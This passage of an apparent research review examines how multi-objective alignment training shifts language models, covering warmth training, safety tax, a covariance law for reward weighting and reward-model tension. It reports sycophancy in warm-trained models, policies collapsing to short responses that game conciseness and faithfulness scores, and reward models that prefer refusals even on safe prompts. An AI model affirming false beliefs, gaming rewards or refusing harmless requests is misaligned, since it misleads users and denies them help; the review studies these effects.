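Results in the supplement suggest instead that GRPO hardly changed the models, perhaps because the run was too short or the learning rate too low. The researchers tested their models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After GRPO, four of the seven models had exactly the same score as before, and the other three had moved by 0.1 or 0.2 points. After joint DPO, the changes ranged from −1.3 to +2.2 points. If so, the GRPO results are weak evidence of how well the algorithm handles two dimensions.

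The source of GRPO's rewards is also unclear. GRPO scores fresh responses from the policy, but the participants had rated a fixed set of 1,761 responses from another model. The supplement gives the reward for each rating (for toxicity, "strongly disagree" is worth 1.0, "disagree" 0.8, "neutral" 0.5, "agree" 0.2 and "strongly agree" 0), but not how a fresh response gets a rating. The researchers ran GRPO only on the joint target, so the study can't show whether GRPO does worse with joint training than with training on one dimension.

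### The form of the labels

The choice of labels had effects as large as the choice of targets. Ali and colleagues trained separate DPO policies on toxicity alone, changing either the rating scale or how they handled disagreement among raters. Each response had 3.1 raters on average, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases across the five dimensions.

| Toxicity labels | Effect on toxicity |
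|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Average of the raters | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale, and keeping every rating reduced it 53% more than taking a majority vote. Majority voting and adding emotional awareness as a second target each made the toxicity reduction 0.084 smaller, so a developer who measured only the final policy could easily mistake one problem for the other.

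The amount of data probably explains part of these differences. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers on the five-point scale, which creates ties. A response rated "agree" and another rated "strongly agree" no longer form a preference pair once those answers are merged. Requiring unanimity discards far more data, leaving roughly 260 of the 1,761 responses.

The averaged ratings are better evidence that disagreement is itself informative. Averaging and majority voting both produce one label per response, but averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than voting did. With about three raters and five possible answers, votes often tied, and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority voting on this dataset was therefore much like using a single rater and had a similar effect.

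### Changing who gives the ratings

The results also depended on who supplied the ratings. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White participants'. Ali and colleagues trained separate policies on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Policies trained on women's toxicity ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings produced scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'.

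Choosing between women's and men's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to emotional awareness (p = 0.860). The contrasts in emotional awareness by political orientation (p = 0.500) and ethnicity (p = 0.880) also made no significant difference to toxicity. Ali and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a group's preferences without unintended shifts on unrelated dimensions.

That conclusion is too broad, because their single-target results show large effects on the other dimension. The null results come from comparing two policies trained on the same dimension, so subtracting one score from the other removes any side effect they share. These null results support the narrower claim that changing the raters while keeping the target had no detectable side effect. The differences on the target dimension were also small, and a small effect elsewhere could have gone undetected.

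### Training a model to be warm

Ali and colleagues' policies became gentler, but apart from the MMLU scores the study doesn't measure whether their answers were right. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the accuracy of warmer models directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models, from Llama-8b with 8 billion parameters to the much larger GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples without a reward.

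The training examples came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 responses in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy, and the researchers checked a sample of 50. After two passes through this data, the models were clearly warmer according to human raters and an automatic measure, which compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said".

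The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points, well below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract but still large relative to many of the original error rates.

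The gap changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or beliefs.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.43 |
| An emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Deference to the model in particular | 5.24 |
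| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. The rise with wrong beliefs measures sycophancy, which Ibrahim and colleagues define as affirming what users say they believe, whether or not it is correct. They tested this by asking the same question (for example, what the capital of France is) with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is London". Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

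Several controls suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. Warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made fewer errors than the warm models throughout. Instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, though less consistently.

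### How much of the loss comes from warmth?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It compares warm models with controls trained on the same data, and attributes much of the damage from fine-tuning on ShareGPT to distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differ from the text the model would otherwise produce or encounter. Imitating them can therefore do harm whatever their tone.

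The cold models are the best evidence that the conversations themselves didn't reduce accuracy, since they were trained on the same conversations and lost little or no accuracy. But cold rewriting also makes answers more direct and concise. Llama-70b did better after cold training, which suggests that this style may improve accuracy and could have hidden a loss caused by the conversations. Training on the original, unrewritten responses would be a cleaner test of the conversations' effect.

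Both studies found a tension, but they disagree about how much of the loss to attribute to warmth. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, reinforcement learning centred on empathy improved empathy but weakened factual recall and honesty about beliefs. This result is more relevant to reward modelling than the fine-tuning results because the models were optimising a reward. Adapting the tone to the task did more to improve honesty and reduce sycophancy, while explicit training for warmth improved empathy more consistently. Neither method was better on every task.

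Pushing a model to be accurate can make it cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without a system prompt telling them to put accuracy first. The prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight, but in seven, failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose significantly. About half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test of four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two. These changes came from a prompt rather than from training, but they show that the tension persists in models far more capable than most of those in the training experiments.

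*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model less sycophantic can also make it worse at changing its answer when it should. A test that counts only how often a model resists the user would give such a model a better score.

### The reasoning cost of safety training

Safety training can also reduce accuracy, a loss that *Safety Tax* (2025) calls the "safety tax". The paper examined large reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Training in reasoning had made these models less safe. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset then reduced their harmful output, but it also lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.64 in another model, LIMO.

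The type of safety data affected the trade-off. The researchers also used SafeChain, whose examples came from a larger DeepSeek reasoning model. They expected these familiar examples to do less damage to the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but the examples also reduced that model's harmful output by less than they did in other models. The researchers take this as a sign that the trade-off remains. Two datasets that differ in many respects are weak evidence for that, because a third might do less damage and also reduce harmful output more.

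Researchers don't agree on whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice of general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead leaves the matter to measurement. If J(θ0) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, then

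safety tax = max(0, J(θ0) − J(θ)).

By this definition, the tax is zero if a model reasons as well as before. *SAVeR$^2$* proposes a method intended to achieve this. The method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally trains with several rewards that a program can check.

The evidence so far suggests that the tax varies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance, and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. The survey describes earlier work in which Lin and colleagues found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried, but the survey reports that a slight loss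 remained even with the methods that helped. *Safety Tax* tested only sequential training, and training on safety and reasoning simultaneously may have different effects.

The formula attributes any loss after safety training to the safety content, though fine-tuning the same model on ordinary conversations might have done some of the same damage. That experiment had no control like the cold models in the warmth study, so the 15-point fall is an upper limit on the loss the safety content itself caused, unless ordinary fine-tuning would have improved the model's reasoning.

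### Why some side effects help and others hurt

Researchers had seen side effects in both directions before these experiments. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested models trained on general-purpose human preferences for toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. The training did not specifically target any of these qualities and often made the models worse on them, so better agreement with people's overall preferences did not guarantee trustworthiness.

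A side effect is more likely to be helpful when one change in behaviour improves both dimensions. In the experiment with toxicity and emotional awareness, a model could improve on both by dropping its insults. The uncensored models also had a lot of room to become less toxic. An assistant that was already polite would gain less from either set of labels, and conflicts between the two qualities could then matter more. Repeating the three-policy test on such an assistant would show how much the helpful side effects depend on the model being toxic before training.

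Warmth and accuracy have less in common. When a user is wrong, an accurate reply has to contradict them, and avoiding the contradiction may seem kinder. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this from human conversations, in which people soften hard truths, or from raters who prefer a warm answer to a correct one. Either idea could explain the sycophancy, but they explain less well why warm models made 7.43 points more errors on plain questions, where there was nobody to contradict. Distribution shift seems most plausible as a partial cause of those errors. Rewarding brevity or clarity can also reduce accuracy.

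Some qualities hardly changed. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on MMLU and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. In Ali and colleagues' models, MMLU scores changed by between −1.8 and +2.5 points after training on toxicity alone, and by between −3.7 and +3.2 after training on emotional awareness alone, with no common direction. Chance can easily shift a score on 1,000 questions by a point or two, and two of the models started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a small loss of knowledge could have gone undetected.

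When a side effect is harmful, the next step is to find out which training examples caused it. Li and colleagues adapted a technique for estimating how much training examples contribute to a model's result on each trustworthiness test. If a small part of the data causes most of the harm, a trainer may be able to remove that part without giving up the original target.

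## What decides whether a dimension rises or falls during joint training?

Before-and-after comparisons like these don't show how each dimension changed during training. Those changes are easier to analyse one training step at a time. A step improves a dimension if the responses that gain probability also tend to score well on it. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) turned this idea into a formula and compared it with training runs in which one dimension often peaked and then declined while another kept improving, a pattern they call cross-objective interference.

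### The covariance law

Let p(y) be the current probability of response y to a given prompt, and s(y) its total score. An idealised training step replaces p with the distribution q that maximises

average of s(y) under q − (1/η) KL(q ‖ p).

The step size η sets how far the policy may move. This is the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, with 1/η in place of β and the current policy in place of the fixed reference, so its solution has the same form:

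p⁺(y) = p(y) exp(η s(y)) / Z.

Here Z is the average of exp(η s) under p.

When η is small, exp(η s(y)) is close to 1 + η s(y), and Z is close to 1 + η s̄, where s̄ is the average score. Dividing one by the other and ignoring terms in η² gives

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)].

With η = 0.1, for example, the probability of a response that scores 0.2 above average grows by 2% of its previous value. To find the effect on dimension m, multiply each change in probability by the response's score r_m(y) and add up:

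change in average r_m ≈ η Σ_y p(y) r_m(y) (s(y) − s̄) = η Cov(r_m, s).

The covariance is positive when responses with above-average totals also tend to be above average on dimension m, and negative when they tend to be below average on it. This is the local covariance law. With many prompts, the covariance is calculated among responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts.

If the total is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term for each reward:

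η Cov(r_m, s) = η Σ_j w_j Cov(r_m, r_j).

The term with j = m is w_m Var(r_m), which can't be negative. A dimension's own reward therefore tends to raise it, by an amount that depends on its weight and on how much the responses' scores on it vary. The other rewards can add to this effect or subtract from it. If every response to a prompt gets the same score on a dimension, all these terms are zero and a small step leaves the dimension unchanged, whatever its weight.

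The weighted sum of the dimensions' changes is η Var(s), which is never negative. So if all the weights are positive, the dimensions can't all fall at once.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for rewards rescaled to a variance of 1, so that covariances become correlations. If two such rewards have weights of 1.0 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9, the covariance of the second reward with the total is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, and three quarters of it comes from the first reward. A lightly weighted dimension can therefore improve quickly if it is strongly correlated with a heavily weighted one.

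### Three responses to one request

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a borderline request. It can comply, give safe partial help or refuse.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Partial help | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Refuse | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Average helpfulness is 0.52 and average harmlessness is 0.56. The variances are 0.2016 and 0.2144, and the covariance is −0.1952, since the more helpful responses are less harmless. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness,

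Cov(helpfulness, s) = 0.2016 w − 0.1952 (1 − w), which is positive if w > 0.492;

Cov(harmlessness, s) = 0.2144 (1 − w) − 0.1952 w, which is positive if w < 0.523.

Helpfulness and harmlessness both rise at first only if the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.492 and 0.523. At a weight of 0.6, the covariances are +0.043 for helpfulness and −0.031 for harmlessness, so a step with η = 0.1 raises helpfulness by about 0.004 and lowers harmlessness by about 0.003.

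The result over many steps is different. Each step multiplies the probabilities by exp(η s) again, so the number of steps and η matter only through their product, the total step size t. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) similarly treats the whole path of KL-regularised training as a one-parameter family of distributions. At a weight of 0.6, the policy changes as follows.

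| Total step size t | Comply | Partial help | Refuse | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 | 47% | 43% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 42% | 54% | 4% | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The total scores are 0.68 for partial help, 0.60 for compliance and 0.40 for refusal. Early in training, the policy mostly shifts away from refusal, the most harmless of the three, and harmlessness falls to about 0.45. Partial help then replaces compliance, and harmlessness rises towards 0.8. Helpfulness and harmlessness both end above their starting values for any helpfulness weight between 0.25 and 0.67. This range is more than ten times as wide as the range of weights for which both rise at first.

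The KL penalty determines where on this path training stops, because the best policy under a penalty of β is the one at t = 1/β. With β = 0.1, harmlessness ends at 0.46, lower than it began, but with β = 0.02 it ends at 0.77. In this example, a developer who responded to falling harmlessness by strengthening the penalty would prevent the recovery.

The path would look different without the partial answer. Lu and Jiang work through the case of two responses, one better and one worse on dimension m. If p is the probability of the worse one, then

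Cov(r_m, s) = p (1 − p) (r_good − r_bad) (s_good − s_bad).

When the total score favours the worse response, every step raises that response's log-odds by the same amount, and the dimension falls without recovering. The covariance shrinks towards zero as either response's probability approaches one, so a small covariance can mean that the policy has converged on good responses or on bad ones.

A reward's covariance with the total can also turn from positive to negative during training. Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that removes the correlation between rewards before adding them, which can give a reward a negative weight. In a mathematics run with weights of 1.0 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training, and the effective weights became 2.94 and −2.01. The format reward's covariance with the total was still positive at that point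 (2.94 × 0.98 − 2.01 = 0.87, if the correlation within each prompt was similar), because accurate answers were nearly always well formatted. At those weights, the covariance would turn negative once the correlation fell below 0.68. The format reward later fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

### The training runs

Lu and Jiang trained nine open models, four with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 or 8 billion. They compared nine scalarisation methods, ranging from fixed equal weights, which they call Linear, to methods that change the weights or combine separate gradients during training. Most of their detailed results come from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base version, trained only to predict text, and a version also trained to follow instructions.

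The six datasets covered competition mathematics (MATH-500), school mathematics (GSM8K), instructions that a program can check (IFEval), short Python programs (MBPP), safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) and news summaries (XSum). Each had a main reward, such as accuracy, and one or two others. All six had a conciseness reward, which gave a point to any response shorter than the average of all responses sampled so far in training. Apart from a toxicity classifier for harmlessness, the rewards were simple rules. On the mathematics datasets, for example, a response counted as clear if it had a boxed answer and visible steps.

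The researchers define a dimension as suffering interference if it falls far enough from its peak and at least one other dimension improves after that peak. The fall must exceed both 15% of the dimension's observed range and a noise floor, set at the median absolute deviation of its changes between evaluations. They chose 15% because runs trained on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of their range, while the joint runs used for comparison lost 23 to 45%.

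Under this definition, a dimension can suffer interference and still end above its starting value. In the example with three responses, helpfulness falls from 0.74 towards 0.60 while harmlessness rises, which counts as interference even though both end higher than they began. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B likewise ended far more accurate than it started. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell from 0.48 to between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except one, which hardly changed the model.

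On MATH-500, Lu and Jiang ran the nine methods and one of their own once on each of three small models. Nineteen of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the dimension that declined. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model from the same company, only Linear produced interference.

Those runs used a version of the REINFORCE algorithm without clipping. Clipping is a safeguard in GRPO that ignores parts of an update once a token's probability has changed too much. Lu and Jiang proved that the covariance law still holds with clipping if the ignored part is small compared with the improvement from the full update. When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, 21 of the 30 runs showed interference, and again all but one of those were on the Qwen2.5 models.

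The problem also occurred in larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 on the instruction-tuned Ministral-8B. Of the five larger models, only Qwen3-8B-Base improved on every dimension.

### One target against three

Accuracy might have fallen because reinforcement learning on small models is unstable regardless of the targets. To test this, Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on each reward alone and on all three together, using three random seeds for each setup.

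| Training target | Accuracy | Drop in accuracy from peak | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

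Accuracy ended at 0.535 when trained alone and 0.359 when trained jointly. The joint runs peaked lower, at about 0.50 instead of 0.59, and then lost 0.141, while the accuracy-only runs lost 0.059. Some of the joint runs' decline was therefore instability that also occurs without the other two rewards, but more than half of it came from those rewards.

This is a cleaner comparison than Ali and colleagues could make with toxicity and emotional awareness. Every response in a joint run received an accuracy score, and all the runs had the same number of steps, so a shortage of accuracy data can't explain the result. Accuracy made up only a third of the total reward, which could have slowed learning, but slower learning would not make accuracy fall after rising.

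Training on accuracy alone also raised clarity from 0.030 to 0.893 and halved response length. Adding the other two rewards raised clarity by another 0.10 and cut length to 113 tokens, but lowered accuracy by 0.18.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5 models had already seen MATH-500, so a high score on it may reflect memory as well as reasoning. Given the first 60% of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems, and Qwen3 models gave similar results. The comparison between single-target and joint training is more reliable, because all those runs started from the same model.

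### Brevity as the common factor

The largest losses came with the shortest responses. On MBPP, the only rewards were pass rate and conciseness. Under equal weights, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B's programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed every test fell from 0.565 to 0.424. On XSum, the same model's summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording the model reproduces, fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's own wording appears in the reference, rose from 0.155 to 0.794. A summary can score high on faithfulness with just a few words that are likely to be in the reference.

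The larger models fit this pattern too. The four that lost accuracy ended up writing responses of about 100 tokens, while Qwen3-8B-Base still wrote about 650 and raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 0.31 to 0.80. When Linear did produce interference on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the responses had shrunk to about 210 tokens. The conciseness reward may have encouraged this shortening, because its threshold falls as the responses get shorter.

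Two other papers describe the same problem. In an early experiment for *Think Right* (2025), favouring shorter responses alone sharply reduced both length and accuracy. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) predicts that a plain weighted sum of correctness and conciseness would make responses collapse in length. Both methods reward brevity only when the answer is correct.

Lu and Jiang didn't train on accuracy and clarity without conciseness, so their results can't show how much of the drop on MATH-500 came from conciseness alone. Their experiments are strong evidence that rewarding short responses can damage a harder goal, but much weaker evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness started at 0.999 and stayed there because the classifier detects toxic language, which the model hardly ever used. The experiment could therefore reveal almost nothing about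 interference on that dimension.

On IFEval, the share of constraints that the instruction-tuned model followed rose by 0.19 after training, while its helpfulness score fell by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds. The helpfulness score was a word count capped at 150, so it competed with conciseness by design.

### How well the law fits

Lu and Jiang recorded the covariance between each reward and the total throughout training. The table shows some of these covariances, from runs with equal weights, next to the change in test performance. The GSM8K run used the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, and the others used the instruction-tuned version.

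| Dimension | Change in test score | Average covariance | Training prompts with negative covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | +0.768 | 0.0144 | 0% |
| XSum faithfulness | +0.639 | 0.0030 | 0.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | +0.327 | −0.0001 | 28.6% |
| IFEval helpfulness | −0.04 | 0.0003 | 41.6% |
| MBPP pass rate | −0.141 | 0.0081 | 0% |
| XSum coverage | −0.187 | 0.0004 | 1.9% |

The first two rows fit the law, as do the overall gains in accuracy and clarity on MATH-500. The timing on GSM8K also fits, since the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising and 0.009 after it levelled off.

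The researchers' main example of a warning sign is IFEval helpfulness, which declined and had the largest share of prompts with negative covariance in that experiment. But the law depends on the average covariance over prompts, which was slightly positive. In the last four rows the average has the wrong sign, although three of those averages are very close to zero. MBPP is harder to dismiss because its pass rate fell from the first evaluation onwards, while its covariance was clearly positive on average and negative on almost no prompts.

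Accuracy on MATH-500 is a similar case. Under equal weights, it fell from about 0.50 to 0.36, though it showed almost no negative covariance with the total reward at any stage. *GEOMA*, a proposal for combining rewards, gives conciseness and correctness as its example of anti-correlated rewards. Even if the two were anti-correlated here, accuracy's own term in the total was large enough to keep its covariance with the total from turning negative.

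Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the law being local, meaning that it describes only one step. That explains why the first step can't predict the end point, but not a mismatch in measurements taken throughout training. In the example with three responses, harmlessness falls while its covariance is negative and rises once the covariance turns positive. If real training consisted of many small steps of that kind, a dimension whose covariance stayed positive could not decline.

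Real training differs from the idealised case in three ways that could explain the decline. The formula assumes each response's probability can change separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so making short answers more likely on one problem can shorten the working on another. The covariances come from responses to training prompts, while the declines appeared on test prompts. With only a few responses sampled per prompt, a rare solution that is long and correct may never appear.

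Opposed gradients don't seem to be the cause either. The researchers measured the angle between the gradients of each pair of rewards on three models. The gradients mostly pointed in slightly similar directions and became nearly orthogonal as training went on, so accuracy declined without the persistent gradient conflict that many balancing methods are designed to remove. However, *One Step, One Lead* (2026), which studies training on several subject areas at once, argues that most analyses cover interference within a single step but not interactions between consecutive updates.

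### COVER

The covariance law suggests giving a dimension more weight before its covariance turns negative. In the first version of their paper, in February 2026, Lu and Jiang proposed CTWA, a method for keeping the covariances positive. The latest version replaces it with COVER, short for covariance-floor enforced reweighting.

After each update, COVER measures how strongly each dimension's reward went together with the weight that the update gave each response, including the effect of clipping. It smooths this figure over successive batches to get c̄_m and compares it with a target c*_m. If the figure is too low, COVER raises the dimension's weight:

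log w_m ← log w_m + η_w max(0, c*_m − c̄_m).

With the default rate η_w = 0.05, a target of 0.20 and a measured value of 0.10, the weight grows by about 0.5% in one step. COVER never lowers a weight directly, though a dimension's share of the total weight falls when another weight rises. If all the covariances stay above their targets, training continues with a fixed weighted sum.

The results on MATH-500 depend on the target. These figures are averages over three seeds for the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model.

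| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Linear) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 (default) | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

On average, COVER did no better than equal weights at its default target. A comparison of single runs favoured COVER, which lost 0.04 from its peak against 0.14 for Linear, but the averages are more reliable. The gain at a target of 0.40 came with longer responses and a large shift of weight to accuracy, and accuracy still ended 0.10 below the accuracy-only result.

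At targets of 0.20 and above, the measured covariance never reached the target, so COVER acted as a schedule that raised the accuracy weight at every step. A developer might get much the same result by setting a higher weight at the start, but Lu and Jiang tested that alternative only on IFEval. There, the model trained with COVER followed more constraints than one trained with COVER's average weights held fixed (0.714 against 0.676), but scored lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764). This suggests that the timing of weight changes can affect the balance between the two objectives, though it doesn't show that COVER's balance is better.

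COVER worked best where a dimension declined slowly. On MBPP, it reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. On XSum, it adjusted the weights too slowly. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, when COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. Coverage ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under equal weights, and faithfulness also ended lower than under equal weights.

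Results were also less stable on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. A target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but some runs with higher targets collapsed. On GSM8K, where accuracy and clarity improved together, COVER did little harm. It still raised the accuracy weight on 77% of steps, because covariance shrinks when a dimension levels off as well as when it is about to decline. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one dimension at the expense of conciseness, so it changes the balance between the two without removing the trade-off.

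### Why some models and not others?

The covariance law doesn't explain why the same rewards and training procedure produced interference on Qwen2.5 and hardly any on Qwen3. Lu and Jiang offer a second explanation, based on the shape of each model's reward landscape, where height is the total score and training always moves uphill. Some landscapes are steep everywhere except near the summit, while others have flat regions lower down where progress almost stops. A policy could stall there, giving short, tidy answers that earn the easy rewards but are often wrong.

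The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition makes this exact. If V is the policy's average total score and V* the best possible, the condition requires

½ ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ (V* − V)

for some positive number μ. A policy far below the best score must then have a large gradient, so it can't stall. In Lu and Jiang's formula, μ is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability, when that response has a high score, and when the gradients from its individual tokens reinforce one another. All three can differ between models. But the condition concerns only the total score, so even a model that meets it can improve overall while one dimension falls.

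The account remains largely untested. Calculating the token-level quantities in the formula takes too much compute for models of this size, so nobody has checked whether they are more favourable in Qwen3. The available figures don't obviously support the account. Ministral-8B started with an accuracy of 0.74 and declined, while Qwen3-8B-Base started at 0.31 on MATH-500 and improved. However, accuracy is only a rough guide to the probability of the best response, which must also be clear and short.

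Under Lu and Jiang's own assumption, the formula also never gives a positive μ for a policy that still has room to improve. They assume that, until a policy is optimal, no token in its responses has a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε. Even in the most favourable case, μ is positive only if the odds of the best response exceed 2/(ε√L), where L is its length in tokens. But the assumption implies that those odds can't exceed (1 − ε)/(εL). With ε = 0.01 and 100 tokens, the odds would have to be above 20 but can't be above 0.99. The required odds are higher than the maximum possible odds for every ε and L.

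Flat regions may still be part of the explanation, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are. Lu and Jiang regard it mainly as an explanatory framework. They also tried projecting token gradients towards a shared direction during training so that the gradients would reinforce one another, but this did not bring the gains they wanted.

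## What happens inside a reward model trained on two objectives?

Objectives can interfere with each other in the reward model, before policy training begins. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) looked for this interference in 54 small reward models. These were built from three sizes of SmolLM2 and three of GPT-2, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters. Each base model was trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, or both, with three random seeds for each combination. Every reward model produced a single score and was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

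Tanwar and Atanasova tested the models on three public benchmarks. RewardBench mostly tests whether a reward model can choose the better of two answers, RewardBench 2 tests whether it can find the best of several, and RM-Bench tests whether it can detect small differences in content. The researchers counted the chat and reasoning tests as helpfulness tests and the safety tests as harmlessness tests.

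### Two specialists and a mixed model

The table shows average accuracy on six of the RewardBench tests, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Right choice | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | Better answer | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar, adversarial "neighbor" pairs | Answer that follows the instruction | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
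| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe prompts with alarming words | Answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

Each specialist usually scored best on its own objective. One exception was safe prompts that sound dangerous, which count as harmlessness tests even though the better response is to answer. The mixed model often scored well below the better specialist, most clearly on dangerous requests, and Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence of interference.

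However, some of the specialists' high scores come from preferring the same kind of response for almost every prompt. The harmlessness specialist preferred the refusal in nearly every XSTest pair, whether or not the prompt was safe, and the helpfulness specialist nearly always preferred the answer. Averaged over the two XSTest sets, they scored 52% and 51%, while the mixed model scored 75%. The two safety sets in RM-Bench give a similar result (54%, 50% and 71%). The mixed model scored below a specialist on each set, but it was the only one of the three that distinguished safe from unsafe prompts well enough to be useful.

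The other exception was LLMBar. Each of its adversarial pairs contains an answer that follows the instruction and one that looks good but doesn't. The harmlessness specialist scored 64 to 74% on the four adversarial sets, while the helpfulness specialist scored only 21 to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to superficially helpful answers. But the same specialist scored the better answer higher in only 18% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs. A model that gave lower scores to elaborate, forthcoming answers would produce both results, so the specialist's success on LLMBar may have little to do with detecting whether an answer follows the instruction.

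### How much does the mixed model keep?

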